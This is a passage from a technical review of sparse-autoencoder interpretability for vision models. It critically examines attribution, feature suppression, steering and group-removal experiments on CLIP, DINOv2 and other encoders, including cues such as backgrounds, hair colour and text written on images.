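When attention and MLP layers come after the SAE, there is no fixed matrix $W'$. Attention can move a feature's contribution from one patch to another or drop it, and an MLP can respond to two features together but to neither alone. The rate at which a feature affects the output therefore varies between images, and within one image it varies as the feature's activation goes from its full value to zero. Activation times gradient accounts for the variation between images but not for the variation within one.

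A direct linear measure can badly misjudge a component's effect on the output. In experiments on reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, *reward-lens* (2026) compared what each of 64 components adds directly to the final score with the effect of replacing its activations. On one pair of answers, the last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. The first MLP layer acts through the layers above it, so its direct contribution was unremarkable, but replacing its activations had the largest effect, 30.31. A logit lens on an early layer of a vision encoder would also miss such indirect effects.

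Gradients do follow the indirect routes, and they often rank components well. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.838 between gradient estimates and exact interventions, rising above 0.95 among the top 5% of estimates. But gradients can underestimate important components and so leave them out of the top ranks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) mentions a known case, saturated attention. If a token's attention to a patch is almost zero, a small change in the patch barely affects the output and the gradient is close to zero, although a large change could redirect the attention completely.

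Normalisation is apparently not the main source of error in deeper networks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 Small and retrained it to work without them. This did not make gradient estimates more accurate, which suggests that the error comes mainly from attention and the MLPs. The two-feature example is therefore a good model of CLIP's last step, but it explains only part of the error in earlier layers.

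The output $y$ can also be another feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to trace a feature on the class token back to the patch features that support it, which could help explain how the encoder computes a feature that matters for the label. This adds a source of error, because the gradient passes through the second SAE's encoder. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) points out that the cut-offs in that encoder make the response less linear, by an amount that nobody has yet measured. A feature just below the cut-off has a gradient of zero even if a slightly larger input would switch it on.

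Feature scores may also improve the heatmaps that show which patches mattered. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, combined each feature's activation with its gradient and used the result to correct these heatmaps for a standard vision transformer and for CLIP. The corrected heatmaps did better on three measures of faithfulness for chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs. This supports the idea that activation and gradient together carry useful information, but the evaluation tested the choice of patches, not the features themselves.

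### How much ten features can explain

A ranking can put features in the right order without showing whether the top few are enough to explain a prediction. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) tested this on a standard vision transformer, SigLIP and DINOv2. Its SAE, GB-SAE, has 6,144 features, at most 32 of which are active on a token. It learns one dictionary that all three encoders share and a private one for each.

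For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on the average of the image's tokens and then froze it. They replaced the classifier's input with the SAE's reconstruction, ranked the features by their contribution to the correct class's score $\ell$, and either kept only the top $k$ or removed them. Two measures record the relative change in the score, averaged over images:

$$\text{Suff@}k = \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{keep}}}{|\ell_{\text{full}}|}, \qquad \text{Comp@}k = \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{removed}}}{|\ell_{\text{full}}|}$$

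The first measures sufficiency, and lower is better. The second, comprehensiveness, is a scaled version of necessity, and higher is better. Zhu and Luo also counted how often the predicted class matched the full dictionary's prediction. With only the top ten shared features, it matched on 62 to 88% of images, depending on the encoder. With those ten removed, it matched on 26 to 48%.

Ten features out of thousands thus decide the label on most images. Removing them changed between 52 and 74% of predictions, which is the more informative result because it means the classifier depended on those features.

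The ranking selects features that favour one class, so keeping only these features removes most of the evidence for rival classes. This makes the sufficiency result easier to obtain than it looks, as with the "on" masks in CLIP. Repeating the test with the top ten features of the runner-up class would show how much of the 62 to 88% comes from this selection. Zhu and Luo's baseline, a dictionary of random directions, doesn't control for the selection.

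Both percentages measure agreement with the prediction from GB-SAE's full reconstruction, not from the encoder's original features, and the reconstruction recovers only about 60% of the variance. If the reconstruction gave the same label as the original features on 80% of images, 88% agreement with the reconstruction would guarantee only 68% agreement with the original features. The test therefore shows that a few features dominate the classifier's decisions on the reconstruction. Extending that conclusion to the encoder's original features would require a second comparison, against the predictions made from those features.

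*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) objects more generally to judging explanations by deletion. It argues that an explanation is faithful only if it has an explicit rule for combining the concepts into an output, and that output matches the model's. For a linear classifier the rule is a weighted sum, so Zhu and Luo could run this check by comparing the sum over ten features with the score from the original activations. A ranked list of features for CLIP's earlier layers comes with no such rule, and an accurate ranking alone would not predict what the encoder does when several features change together.

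## Suppressing a named feature or altering what it responds to

Rankings by effect don't depend on what the top features represent. A hypothesis about a named feature is stronger, for example that CLIP recognises blue jays by a feature for blue feathers. Researchers can test this by suppressing the feature inside the network or by changing the feathers in the photograph.

### Suppressing feathers and sand

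A set of demonstrations on CLIP and DINOv2 shows the internal test at its simplest. The bird classifier is a linear probe on CLIP that distinguishes 200 species with 79.9% accuracy, and an SAE with 24,576 features reads the layer before the last. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "blue jay". The user selects patches on the wing, and an interface lists the features most active there, each with its top images. One of them appears to represent blue feathers. The user lowers its activation and reruns the rest of the network. There are four examples with birds:

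| Photograph | Suppressed feature | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | red feathers | field sparrow |

Each new label is a similar species that lacks the suppressed trait. Five more examples use a probe on DINOv2 that assigns one of 151 classes to each patch. Suppressing a sand feature across the whole image changed the sand's predicted labels to "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing a bed feature caused the pillows to be labeled "pillow" and the bedspread "table". The other three suppressions removed a painting, a toilet and several cars from the predictions.

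All nine cases are illustrations, with no average over many images and no comparison with other features. The only numbers given, such as the 79.9%, describe the probes before any intervention.

The new labels are also weaker evidence for the features' names than they seem. If the blue jay's score is 10 and the nutcracker's is 8, with all other species lower, the label changes to "nutcracker" whenever removing a feature lowers the blue jay's score by over 2 points more than the nutcracker's. That feature could represent blue feathers, a crest or a garden feeder. A better test of the name would be to compare all 200 scores before and after the removal, because removing a feature for blue feathers should also lower the scores of other blue species.

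In the segmentation examples, the rest of the picture stayed almost the same, but this may not show that the features work independently. If the sand feature is inactive on the sky, setting it to zero there changes nothing, so we would expect the sky to stay the same anyway. Suppressing the "car" feature also removed a van, so the feature's name is probably too narrow.

The interface also lets users set a feature below zero. SAE activations are never negative on real images, so a negative value adds the opposite of the feature's direction to the token as well as removing the evidence the feature provided. A test of whether a feature is necessary therefore has to reduce it to zero and no further.

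### Which features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can change CLIP's output in a specific way. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and had CLIP compare each image with 5,000 words, which gives a probability $P_i(v)$ for each word $v$ on image $i$. They then fixed one feature at a high activation on every token and recorded the new probabilities $\tilde P_i(v)$. The feature's steerability is

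$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_v \big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If the probability starts out thinly spread and the feature divides all of it equally among $n$ words, $S_f$ is about $1/n$. A feature that makes CLIP output "dragon" for every image scores close to 1. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, meaning it concentrates the output on fewer than about ten words. The measure does not account for what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one that promotes two words for the same thing.

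In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The steerable share was typically 10 to 15% in the deeper layers, and it was similar for the encoder's original units. A quarter of the last layer's features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of its units reached about 50. But this compares 12,000 features with about 190 units, so the units reached more words per component. The SAE's advantage here comes from having 64 times as many components.

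Being able to steer with a feature does not show that CLIP uses it. These tests used an activation of 150 because higher values had no further effect. At that strength, the feature's direction outweighs everything else in the token, so the result should be close to that of the logit lens. A dragon feature may therefore turn a teapot into a dragon even if CLIP does not need that feature to recognise dragons.

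### Hair colour, backgrounds and misleading text

Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features on tasks where CLIP relies on a misleading cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to classify gender and the misleading cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird images pasted onto water or land backgrounds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the misleading cue is the background. Both tasks have four groups of images, one for each combination of class and cue, and the accuracy on the worst group shows how much the cue misleads the classifier.

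For each layer, they selected the features whose mean activation was at least a threshold $\tau$ higher on images with the cue than on images without it. They set these features to zero and chose $\tau$ on validation images using one of two rules. The strict rule maximizes overall and worst-group accuracy together, while the relaxed rule allows a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. They then measured accuracy on separate test images and repeated the procedure with the original units and with random features.

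| Best worst-group accuracy | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| SAE features suppressed | 81.11% (layers 7, 8) | 86.67% (layer 9) | 24.61% (layer 2) | 36.60% (layer 5) |
| Original units suppressed | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Random features suppressed | 77.78% | 78.89% | 22.43% | 22.59% |

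The comparison with units matters most, because the random sets probably contained many inactive features. Suppressing units chosen by the same rule helped much less on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds. This suggests the SAE separates the misleading cue from useful evidence better than the original units do.

The strict gains are small. All the CelebA worst-group figures are multiples of 1/180, which implies a group of 180 images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% is six more images classified correctly. The relaxed gain is 16 images. Taking the best of 12 layers and up to five SAEs also exaggerates the improvement. However, the effect on CelebA is consistent. None of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE fell below the baseline under the strict rule, and at layer 7 all five SAEs gained at least five images.

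The Waterbirds results are less convincing. Under the strict rule, five of the 36 combinations improved worst-group accuracy, two lowered it and 29 left it unchanged. The main results table lists a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% alongside an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the full results show that these come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, barely above the baseline of 68.81%, and the other SAE lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%. These results only weakly support Joseph and colleagues' suggestion that backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and that local details such as hair are easiest to separate in later ones.

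Misleading text gave larger effects. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP may label it a tiger. Joseph and colleagues added text to images from 100 ImageNet classes, selected the last-layer features that became more active, and included any others with similar directions. Suppressing the resulting 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, cost 0.7 points of ordinary ImageNet accuracy. They tested the method on three collections of photographs with misleading text and compared it with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the text prompt:

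| Accuracy | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppression alone beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, and by one point. But the 25-point gain on the third collection is strong evidence that the suppressed features carried much of the text's influence on the label, even without a random control. Removing 495 arbitrary features might damage CLIP, but it is unlikely to correct a quarter of its answers.

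These experiments tested sets of features, so they don't show how much any one feature contributed. *SALVE* (2025) comes closer to a single-feature test. Suppressing the dominant feature of a class in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer made the classifier fail on that class, while accuracy on the others held up. The transformer needed a weaker intervention, partly because its scores were less confident, so a rival class could overtake sooner. The strength needed to change a label therefore depends on the margin between the top class and its rival as well as on the feature. *SALVE* also notes that other features may still support the class after the dominant one is suppressed.

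### Reddening images of skin

Dreyer and colleagues tested a named feature by editing the image. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, to separate melanoma from other lesions in the ISIC 2019 dataset. Two of the features with the highest attribution scores were for a red or pink hue in the background, with mean relevance of 4.9% and 2.8%, and both supported "non-melanoma". If the classifier relies on redness, reddening the images should make it miss melanomas.

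They doubled the red channel of every test image, capping it at the maximum:

| Accuracy | Original images | Reddened images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Non-melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so reddening mainly moved images from one label to the other, in the direction the scores had predicted, rather than just making them harder to classify.

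This shows that the classifier depends on the cue, but not that it depends on those two features. Doubling the red channel changes every feature that responds to colour, brightness or contrast. It also reddens both the background and the lesion, whose colour a dermatologist might legitimately consider. The edit may also be much larger than the natural variation in redness, which would explain a 20-point loss even though the features' relevance is only a few per cent.

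A second experiment brought the test closer to the features. Dreyer and colleagues took non-melanoma images on which one of the red features was strongly active and others on which it was weak, and subtracted the mean vector of the weak group from that of the strong group. This gave a "red" direction $u$. They then trained a new classifier on vectors with random noise along that direction:

$$x' = x + 0.5\,(p - 0.5)\,u, \qquad p \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

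Because the noise is independent of the diagnosis, a classifier that relies heavily on this direction makes more mistakes in training. Reddening the images lowered the new classifier's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the original, with standard errors of about 2 points. Most of the original classifier's loss therefore depended on this direction or something close to it.

But $u$ is the difference between redder and less red photographs, not the direction that the SAE learned, so it includes anything else that differs between them, such as skin type or lighting. One could test the two features themselves by setting them to zero in the reddened images and measuring how far melanoma accuracy recovers towards 80.5%.

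### Blurring parts of an aircraft

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares the two kinds of edit most directly. The classifier is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that identifies 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and Sharma applied an SAE with 8,192 features to each position. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cockpit regions, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 patches that most activated each one.

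In the image test, Sharma blurred either the selected patch or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and used random regions of the same image as controls. In the internal test, Sharma set the feature to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions, using the SAE's full reconstruction as the baseline.

| Average over eight features | Fall in the correct class's score | Labels changed |
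|---|---|---|
| Selected patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 3 block around the selected patch blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Feature suppressed at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature suppressed everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the regions selected using the features lowered the score far more than blurring random ones, most clearly with the 3 × 3 block. The blur also lowered the feature's activation, by 1.578 for the selected block and 0.286 for the random one. Yet suppressing the feature everywhere lowered the score only about 2% as much as blurring the selected block did. Sharma concludes that single features are "not necessarily clean and independently decisive causal units" and that the evidence for a class is spread over several features and positions.

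Across the eight features, the damage from blurring a feature's region gave no indication of how much the feature itself mattered. The rank correlation between the two effects is −0.07. A feature for the fairings under the wings had the largest effect in the image test, where blurring the block lowered the score by 5.846 and changed 54% of labels, but the smallest effect in the internal test, 0.012. A feature whose top 50 patches all showed Boeing 747s had the largest internal effect, 0.237, but even removing this feature changed no labels.

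Part of the gap comes from the size of the edits. A 3 × 3 block covers up to 18% of the picture and affects every feature active there, while suppression affects only one feature. Suppressing a feature everywhere had 14 times the average effect of suppressing it only at its most active position. If the effects at each position add up, the features must be active at many positions, which fits Sharma's observation that they also respond to nearby structures. The SAE may also contribute to the gap. It recovers 99.8% of the variance, and if it needs many active features to do so, each carries only a small part of the evidence.

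Both controls could be stricter. A random block may contain mostly sky, and blurring sky should matter less than blurring any part of the aircraft. Blurring a different part of the same aircraft would be a fairer control. The random-feature control is weak for the usual reason that most of the features are probably inactive.

### What each kind of edit establishes

Editing a feature inside the encoder changes one known direction, so it can show that the prediction depends on that direction. But it doesn't establish that the direction means "blue feathers", and it may create an activation that no photograph produces. Editing the image changes a visible property that a person can name, but it also changes many features at once, and blurring or recolouring can add artefacts.

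Applied to the blue jay, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | Suppressing the feature lowers the score | Suppressing the feature has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Greying the feathers lowers the score** | The cue and the feature both matter | The cue matters, but other features can carry it |
| **Greying the feathers has no effect** | The feature matters, but probably for something other than blue | No evidence for either |

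The aircraft features are close to the top-right cell. Agreement between the tests is stronger evidence than either result alone because the tests fail for different reasons. A wrong name for the feature affects only the internal test, and a blurring artefact affects only the image test, so it would take two separate errors for both to mislead in the same direction.

Even when the two edits agree, the feathers could matter through other features, while the "blue" feature could matter because it also responds to the sky. Combining the edits can help separate these effects. Suppose the blue jay class scores 5 points above its closest rival, and greying the bird's feathers changes this margin to −1 and turns the feature off. If restoring the feature to its original activation in the grey version raises the margin to 1, the feature accounts for 2 of the 6 points lost by greying the feathers.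 If greying the feathers had left the feature as active as before, there would be nothing to restore, and the name "blue" would be wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) carries out the first half of such a test, in driving rather than classification. Changing green traffic lights to red in the camera image, while holding the car's past motion and route fixed, strongly changed a few SAE features and switched the planned path from driving on to stopping. The edit identified features that respond to the light's color. Steering those features directly was a separate step. The paper shows two representative edits.

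*From Activation to Intervention* links the two kinds of edit by starting from the activations. It changes the encoder's patch vectors along a feature's direction, then uses a decoder to turn the result back into an image. If suppressing "blue feathers" produces a grey bird, that supports the name, but if the sky also turns grey, the feature covers more than feathers. The image also depends on the decoder, which may turn an unnatural activation into a natural-looking image.

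### How the features were chosen

The choice of features limits how far these results generalise. In the bird and segmentation examples, users found the features by manually exploring images, and the number of unsuccessful attempts is unknown. If suppression changed the label to a plausible alternative for only 5% of features, someone who tried 200 would still find ten good examples. The nine cases therefore show that such features exist, but not how common they are.

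Sharma chose eight readable and varied features from the 100 with the highest activations, without considering their effect on the class. Ranking features by attribution score might have found more influential ones. Sharma also tested each feature on the images where it was most active, and the classifier was probably confident about many of these. For a landing-gear feature that fired only on Boeing 737s, blurring the block lowered the score by 4.3 but changed only 4% of labels. Single features would have been more likely to change the label on images near a decision boundary.

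Dreyer and colleagues selected the red features because they had high attribution scores, and Joseph and colleagues selected sets that improved accuracy on validation images. Both are reasonable ways to find a harmful cue, and using separate test images reduces selection bias in the accuracy figures. But neither method shows what share of recognisable features matter. To estimate that share, a researcher could draw named features at random from those active on new images, write down which classes should gain or lose, and report every result.

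## Removing or amplifying large groups of features

Suppressing single features in the aircraft classifier changed no labels, perhaps partly because the features are redundant. Removing thousands of features at once leaves the classifier with less evidence to use. Ro and colleagues removed between 15% and 85% of an SAE's dictionary for CLIP, then trained a new linear classifier on what remained. Because the classifier is new, these results should be interpreted differently from those of the earlier ablations.

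### Frozen and retrained classifiers

Removing features from a frozen classifier's input shows what the classifier was using, while retraining it on the remaining features shows how much usable information is left. Suppose stripes and mane each identify every zebra, but a classifier relies on stripes alone. Without stripes, the frozen classifier misses every zebra, but a retrained one learns to use the mane and makes no mistakes.

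In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the frozen version to test what the language model BERT needs to predict words. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common answer. They then used BERT's original output layer to predict words from the edited vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

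| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified phrase ends with accuracy well above the 58.5% expected from guessing, but removing that information did no harm, so the output layer apparently didn't depend on it. The control matters most clearly in the last row, where word accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 also lowered it by 82 points.

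A frozen model can also fail because the altered input is unlike anything it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so those photographs still contained most of the information needed to label them.

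Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend retraining, but acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour they set out to explain. *NormLime* (2019) likewise notes that retraining measures how important the removed features are to prediction, not how much one trained model relies on them.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) removed 55 SAE features from a language model whose linear classifier relied on gender in biographies. This eliminated most of the reliance while the classifier was frozen, and retraining the classifier then reduced it slightly further.

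### Scoring features by how far they move

Vision transformers produce a few outlier tokens, patch tokens with unusually large values that often sit in plain background areas. Earlier research found that they lose local detail and hold information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues noticed that when the crop of a photograph shifts by one patch, the outliers jump to different places. They turned this into a measure for SAE features, the contextual dependency score (CDS):

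1. Take the five images on which the feature is most active. From each, cut two crops, one of them shifted by one patch both down and to the right. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the crops share a grid of 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels.
2. Record the feature's activation on the shared patches in each crop, and divide each map by its sum.
3. Compute the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the smallest average distance that activation must travel to turn one map into the other.
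4. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average over the five images.

With $p$ patches along each side of a crop and maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ for image $m$, this gives

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}$$

The diagonal in ViT-B/16 is about 18.4 patches. A feature that stays on the dog's nose in both crops scores 0, and one whose activation moves five patches away scores 0.27. Most features scored low, and Ro and colleagues set the cut-off just above this main group, at 0.14 for ViT-B/16 (about 2.6 patches). They call features below the cut-off local and those above it global.

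The score measures only whether a feature stays in place, so calling a feature "global" is an interpretation. It fits the two smaller of the three CLIP models well. In ViT-B/16, the global features had an average total activation of 83 on outlier tokens and under 2 on ordinary tokens, while the local features were more active on ordinary tokens. But in ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the local features were also more active on outlier tokens, so the two groups are less distinct.

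### The effect on ImageNet accuracy

Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's contribution from every patch token after CLIP's last layer, which left the other group and the reconstruction error in place. They then averaged each image's tokens and trained a new linear classifier.

| | Global / local features | Original | Without global | Without local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7,247 / 17,329 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
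| ViT-L/14 | 4,881 / 27,887 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 10,445 / 22,323 | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |

Removing the global features improved accuracy in all three models. The smallest gain, 0.46 points, could come from tuning, because each figure is the best of five trials with randomly chosen training settings. But accuracy also improved in all three sizes of DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3 (a transformer trained on labelled images), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

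The loss from removing local features is harder to interpret. The local groups are two to six times larger than the global ones, and Ro and colleagues do not report removing random groups for comparison. The loss was also smaller in larger models for DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks that would help: whether the loss exceeds that from removing the same amount of random information, and whether adding the information back restores performance.

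Even with those checks, the experiment could not show which features CLIP uses to assign its own labels. Ro and colleagues edited the patch tokens after the last layer, but CLIP's zero-shot classifier discards those tokens and reads the class token.

### How removing features can raise accuracy

In the 336-pixel model, removing either group of features improved accuracy, but this does not show that the removed features are useless. If it did, both groups would be useless, and the classifier would have to work from the reconstruction error, which holds only 11.5% of the variance. The local features clearly contain information, because removing them lowered the score for labelling each pixel of a scene from 24.89 to 15.48, even though it raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points.

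An example shows how removing features can help a new classifier. Suppose an image has ten ordinary patches, each with the value 1 if the image shows a zebra and 0 if it shows a horse. Some images also have an outlier patch with the value 10 for either animal.

| | Sum over patches | Sum without the outlier feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, with outlier | 20 | 10 |
| Zebra, no outlier | 10 | 10 |
| Horse, with outlier | 10 | 0 |
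| Horse, no outlier | 0 | 0 |

A linear classifier given only the sum can't separate the second and third rows. An SAE feature that fires only on patches above 5 picks out the outlier, and subtracting it separates the animals perfectly. The classifier couldn't have done this because the subtraction depends on a threshold and has to be applied to each patch before the sum.

The patches already contained the information needed to tell zebras from horses, and the subtraction only made it accessible to a linear classifier. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) covers the general case, in which processing can't add information in the classical sense but can create *usable* information for a classifier with limited abilities, much as decrypting a message does. Ro and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their gains and note that the removed features may still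 be useful. Large outliers could plausibly distort the average and make this information harder for a linear classifier to use, though in the 336-pixel model high values remained at the outlier positions after the global features were removed.

A model may have been using features even if suppressing them raises its accuracy with a frozen classifier. For example, suppressing the features for misleading text raised CLIP's accuracy by 25 points on one collection because CLIP had been using them.

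Removing many features without changing performance is better evidence that they are unused, as long as the classifier is frozen. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the "modality gap", the separation between image vectors and text vectors in CLIP and similar encoders. They trained SAEs on both kinds of vector and removed the features that were active on only one kind. This closed the gap without harming performance, whereas most earlier attempts had made performance worse. Comparing images with texts therefore doesn't seem to require these features. They may still hold information about the image, such as signs of cropping, that a newly trained classifier could use.

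### Amplifying every active feature

*Beyond Interpretability* made features stronger instead of removing them. Its method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), works on CLIP's class token after the last layer and needs no labels. It multiplies all active features by $\gamma$, takes the resulting change in the reconstruction, and adds $\lambda$ times that change to the original token. With $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the result is

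$$x' = b_{\text{pre}} + (1+\alpha)\sum_k z_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

VS2 then rescales $x'$ to the length of the original token. The best settings for CIFAR-100 on ViT-B/32 were $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 2.1$, which give $\alpha = 1.05$ and roughly double the contribution of every active feature.

If the reconstruction is accurate, the sum is close to $x - b_{\text{pre}}$, and the formula becomes

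$$x' \approx x + \alpha\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

The individual features no longer appear in the formula. Training starts $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the average activation, so VS2 approximately pushes each image away from the average image. This can correct a bias towards certain class names. Suppose a zebra photograph scores 5.0 for "zebra" and 5.5 for "horse", while the average image scores 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 1$ and ignoring the final normalisation, VS2 doubles the photograph's scores and subtracts those of the average image. The new scores are 10 − 2 = 8 for "zebra" and 11 − 4 = 7 for "horse", so the predicted label changes from "horse" to "zebra".

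A gain from VS2 is therefore weak evidence about what any feature does. One could subtract the average activation without an SAE, but the paper's main comparisons don't include this simpler method.

VS2 improved on zero-shot CLIP on all nine datasets when its SAE had trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset. The paper also estimated how much more would be possible by choosing features that suit the task. This variant, VS2++, finds the 50 training images most similar to the test image according to DINOv2, divides them by label, and amplifies the features that distinguish the main group from the rest. The labels come either from CLIP's own guesses or from the true answers. These are the changes in accuracy for ViT-B/16, in percentage points:

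| | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 (birds) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replaced by its reconstruction | −0.54 | −3.63 | −6.24 |
| VS2 | +4.12 | +1.08 | +1.84 |
| VS2++, CLIP's guesses | +15.18 | +1.96 | +15.84 |
| Same method without an SAE | +15.01 | −1.11 | +15.71 |
| VS2++, true labels | +21.44 | +6.85 | +20.47 |
| Same method without an SAE | +20.16 | +6.45 | +22.99 |

The paper attributes the difference between VS2 and VS2++ to a mismatch between the features that matter for reconstruction and those that matter for the task. That mismatch is likely, since SAE training does not use class labels. But steering with ordinary CLIP vectors from the same neighbours worked almost as well, and better on Tiny-ImageNet with true labels, so most of the extra gain from VS2++ comes from the neighbours and their labels. The paper also steered each image with features from typical examples of its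 true class and reached 97.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Like class-level masking in CLIP, this test gives the model information about the correct class.

An appendix tests whether the features are necessary by setting the active ones to zero in the reconstruction. Accuracy fell from 62.69% to 1.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.49% to 16.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper takes this as confirmation that the features are essential, but, as with PatchSAE, a reconstruction without any features would fail whatever the features meant. Such a reconstruction should also score at chance on Tiny-ImageNet, which is 0.5% for 200 classes, so the remaining 16.11% means that some information about the image must have survived the edit.

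VS2 becomes unreliable when the SAE reconstructs an image badly, because the amplified sum then no longer matches the image. With a single SAE trained on all three datasets, ViT-B/16 gained 4.26 points on CIFAR-100, where the SAE left about 21% of the variance unexplained. It lost 5.84 points on CUB-200, where the unexplained share was 193%, so the reconstruction was worse than using the average. On aircraft photographs, which were not in this SAE's training data, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 24.87% to 18.57%.

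The paper's remedy is to skip steering when an image's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. This brought aircraft accuracy back to 24.87%, but only because almost no aircraft images were steered. The check prevents the loss of accuracy but doesn't make the features useful on unfamiliar images.

### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

Replacing CLIP's class token with its reconstruction lowered accuracy in all three columns of the table. But Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a software toolkit that comes with over 80 trained SAEs and related networks, found that a reconstruction can also improve a model's loss. They inserted reconstructions at each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2:

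| Layer and SAE | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, last layer, TopK on the class token | 6.7622 | 6.7578 |
| CLIP, last layer, ReLU on the class token | 6.7622 | 6.7853 |
| DINO, eighth layer, ReLU on all tokens | 1.8854 | 1.8694 |
| DINO, third layer, ReLU on all tokens | 1.8851 | 2.0061 |

For the TopK SAEs on CLIP, the improvement began at the eighth layer and grew towards the end of the network. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but say the mechanism is unclear.

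The CLIP improvement may not mean better classification. The original model's loss of 6.762 is surprisingly close to $\log 1000 \approx 6.908$, the loss from giving all 1,000 classes equal probability. The calculation apparently left out the factor of about 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities. Without that factor, the loss mainly reflects the margin by which the correct class's similarity exceeds the average over all classes. This margin rose from about 0.146 to 0.150, but it can grow even while another class's similarity overtakes the correct one's. PatchSAE's reconstruction likewise improved CLIP's contrastive loss while lowering its accuracy.

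The full reconstruction therefore can't be treated as equivalent to the original model, and using the wrong baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose removing a group of features from the TopK reconstruction raises the loss from 6.7578 to 6.7600. The right baseline here is the full reconstruction, so the removal did harm, even though it would seem to have helped if compared with the original model's loss of 6.7622.

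## Whether a feature's label describes what drives it

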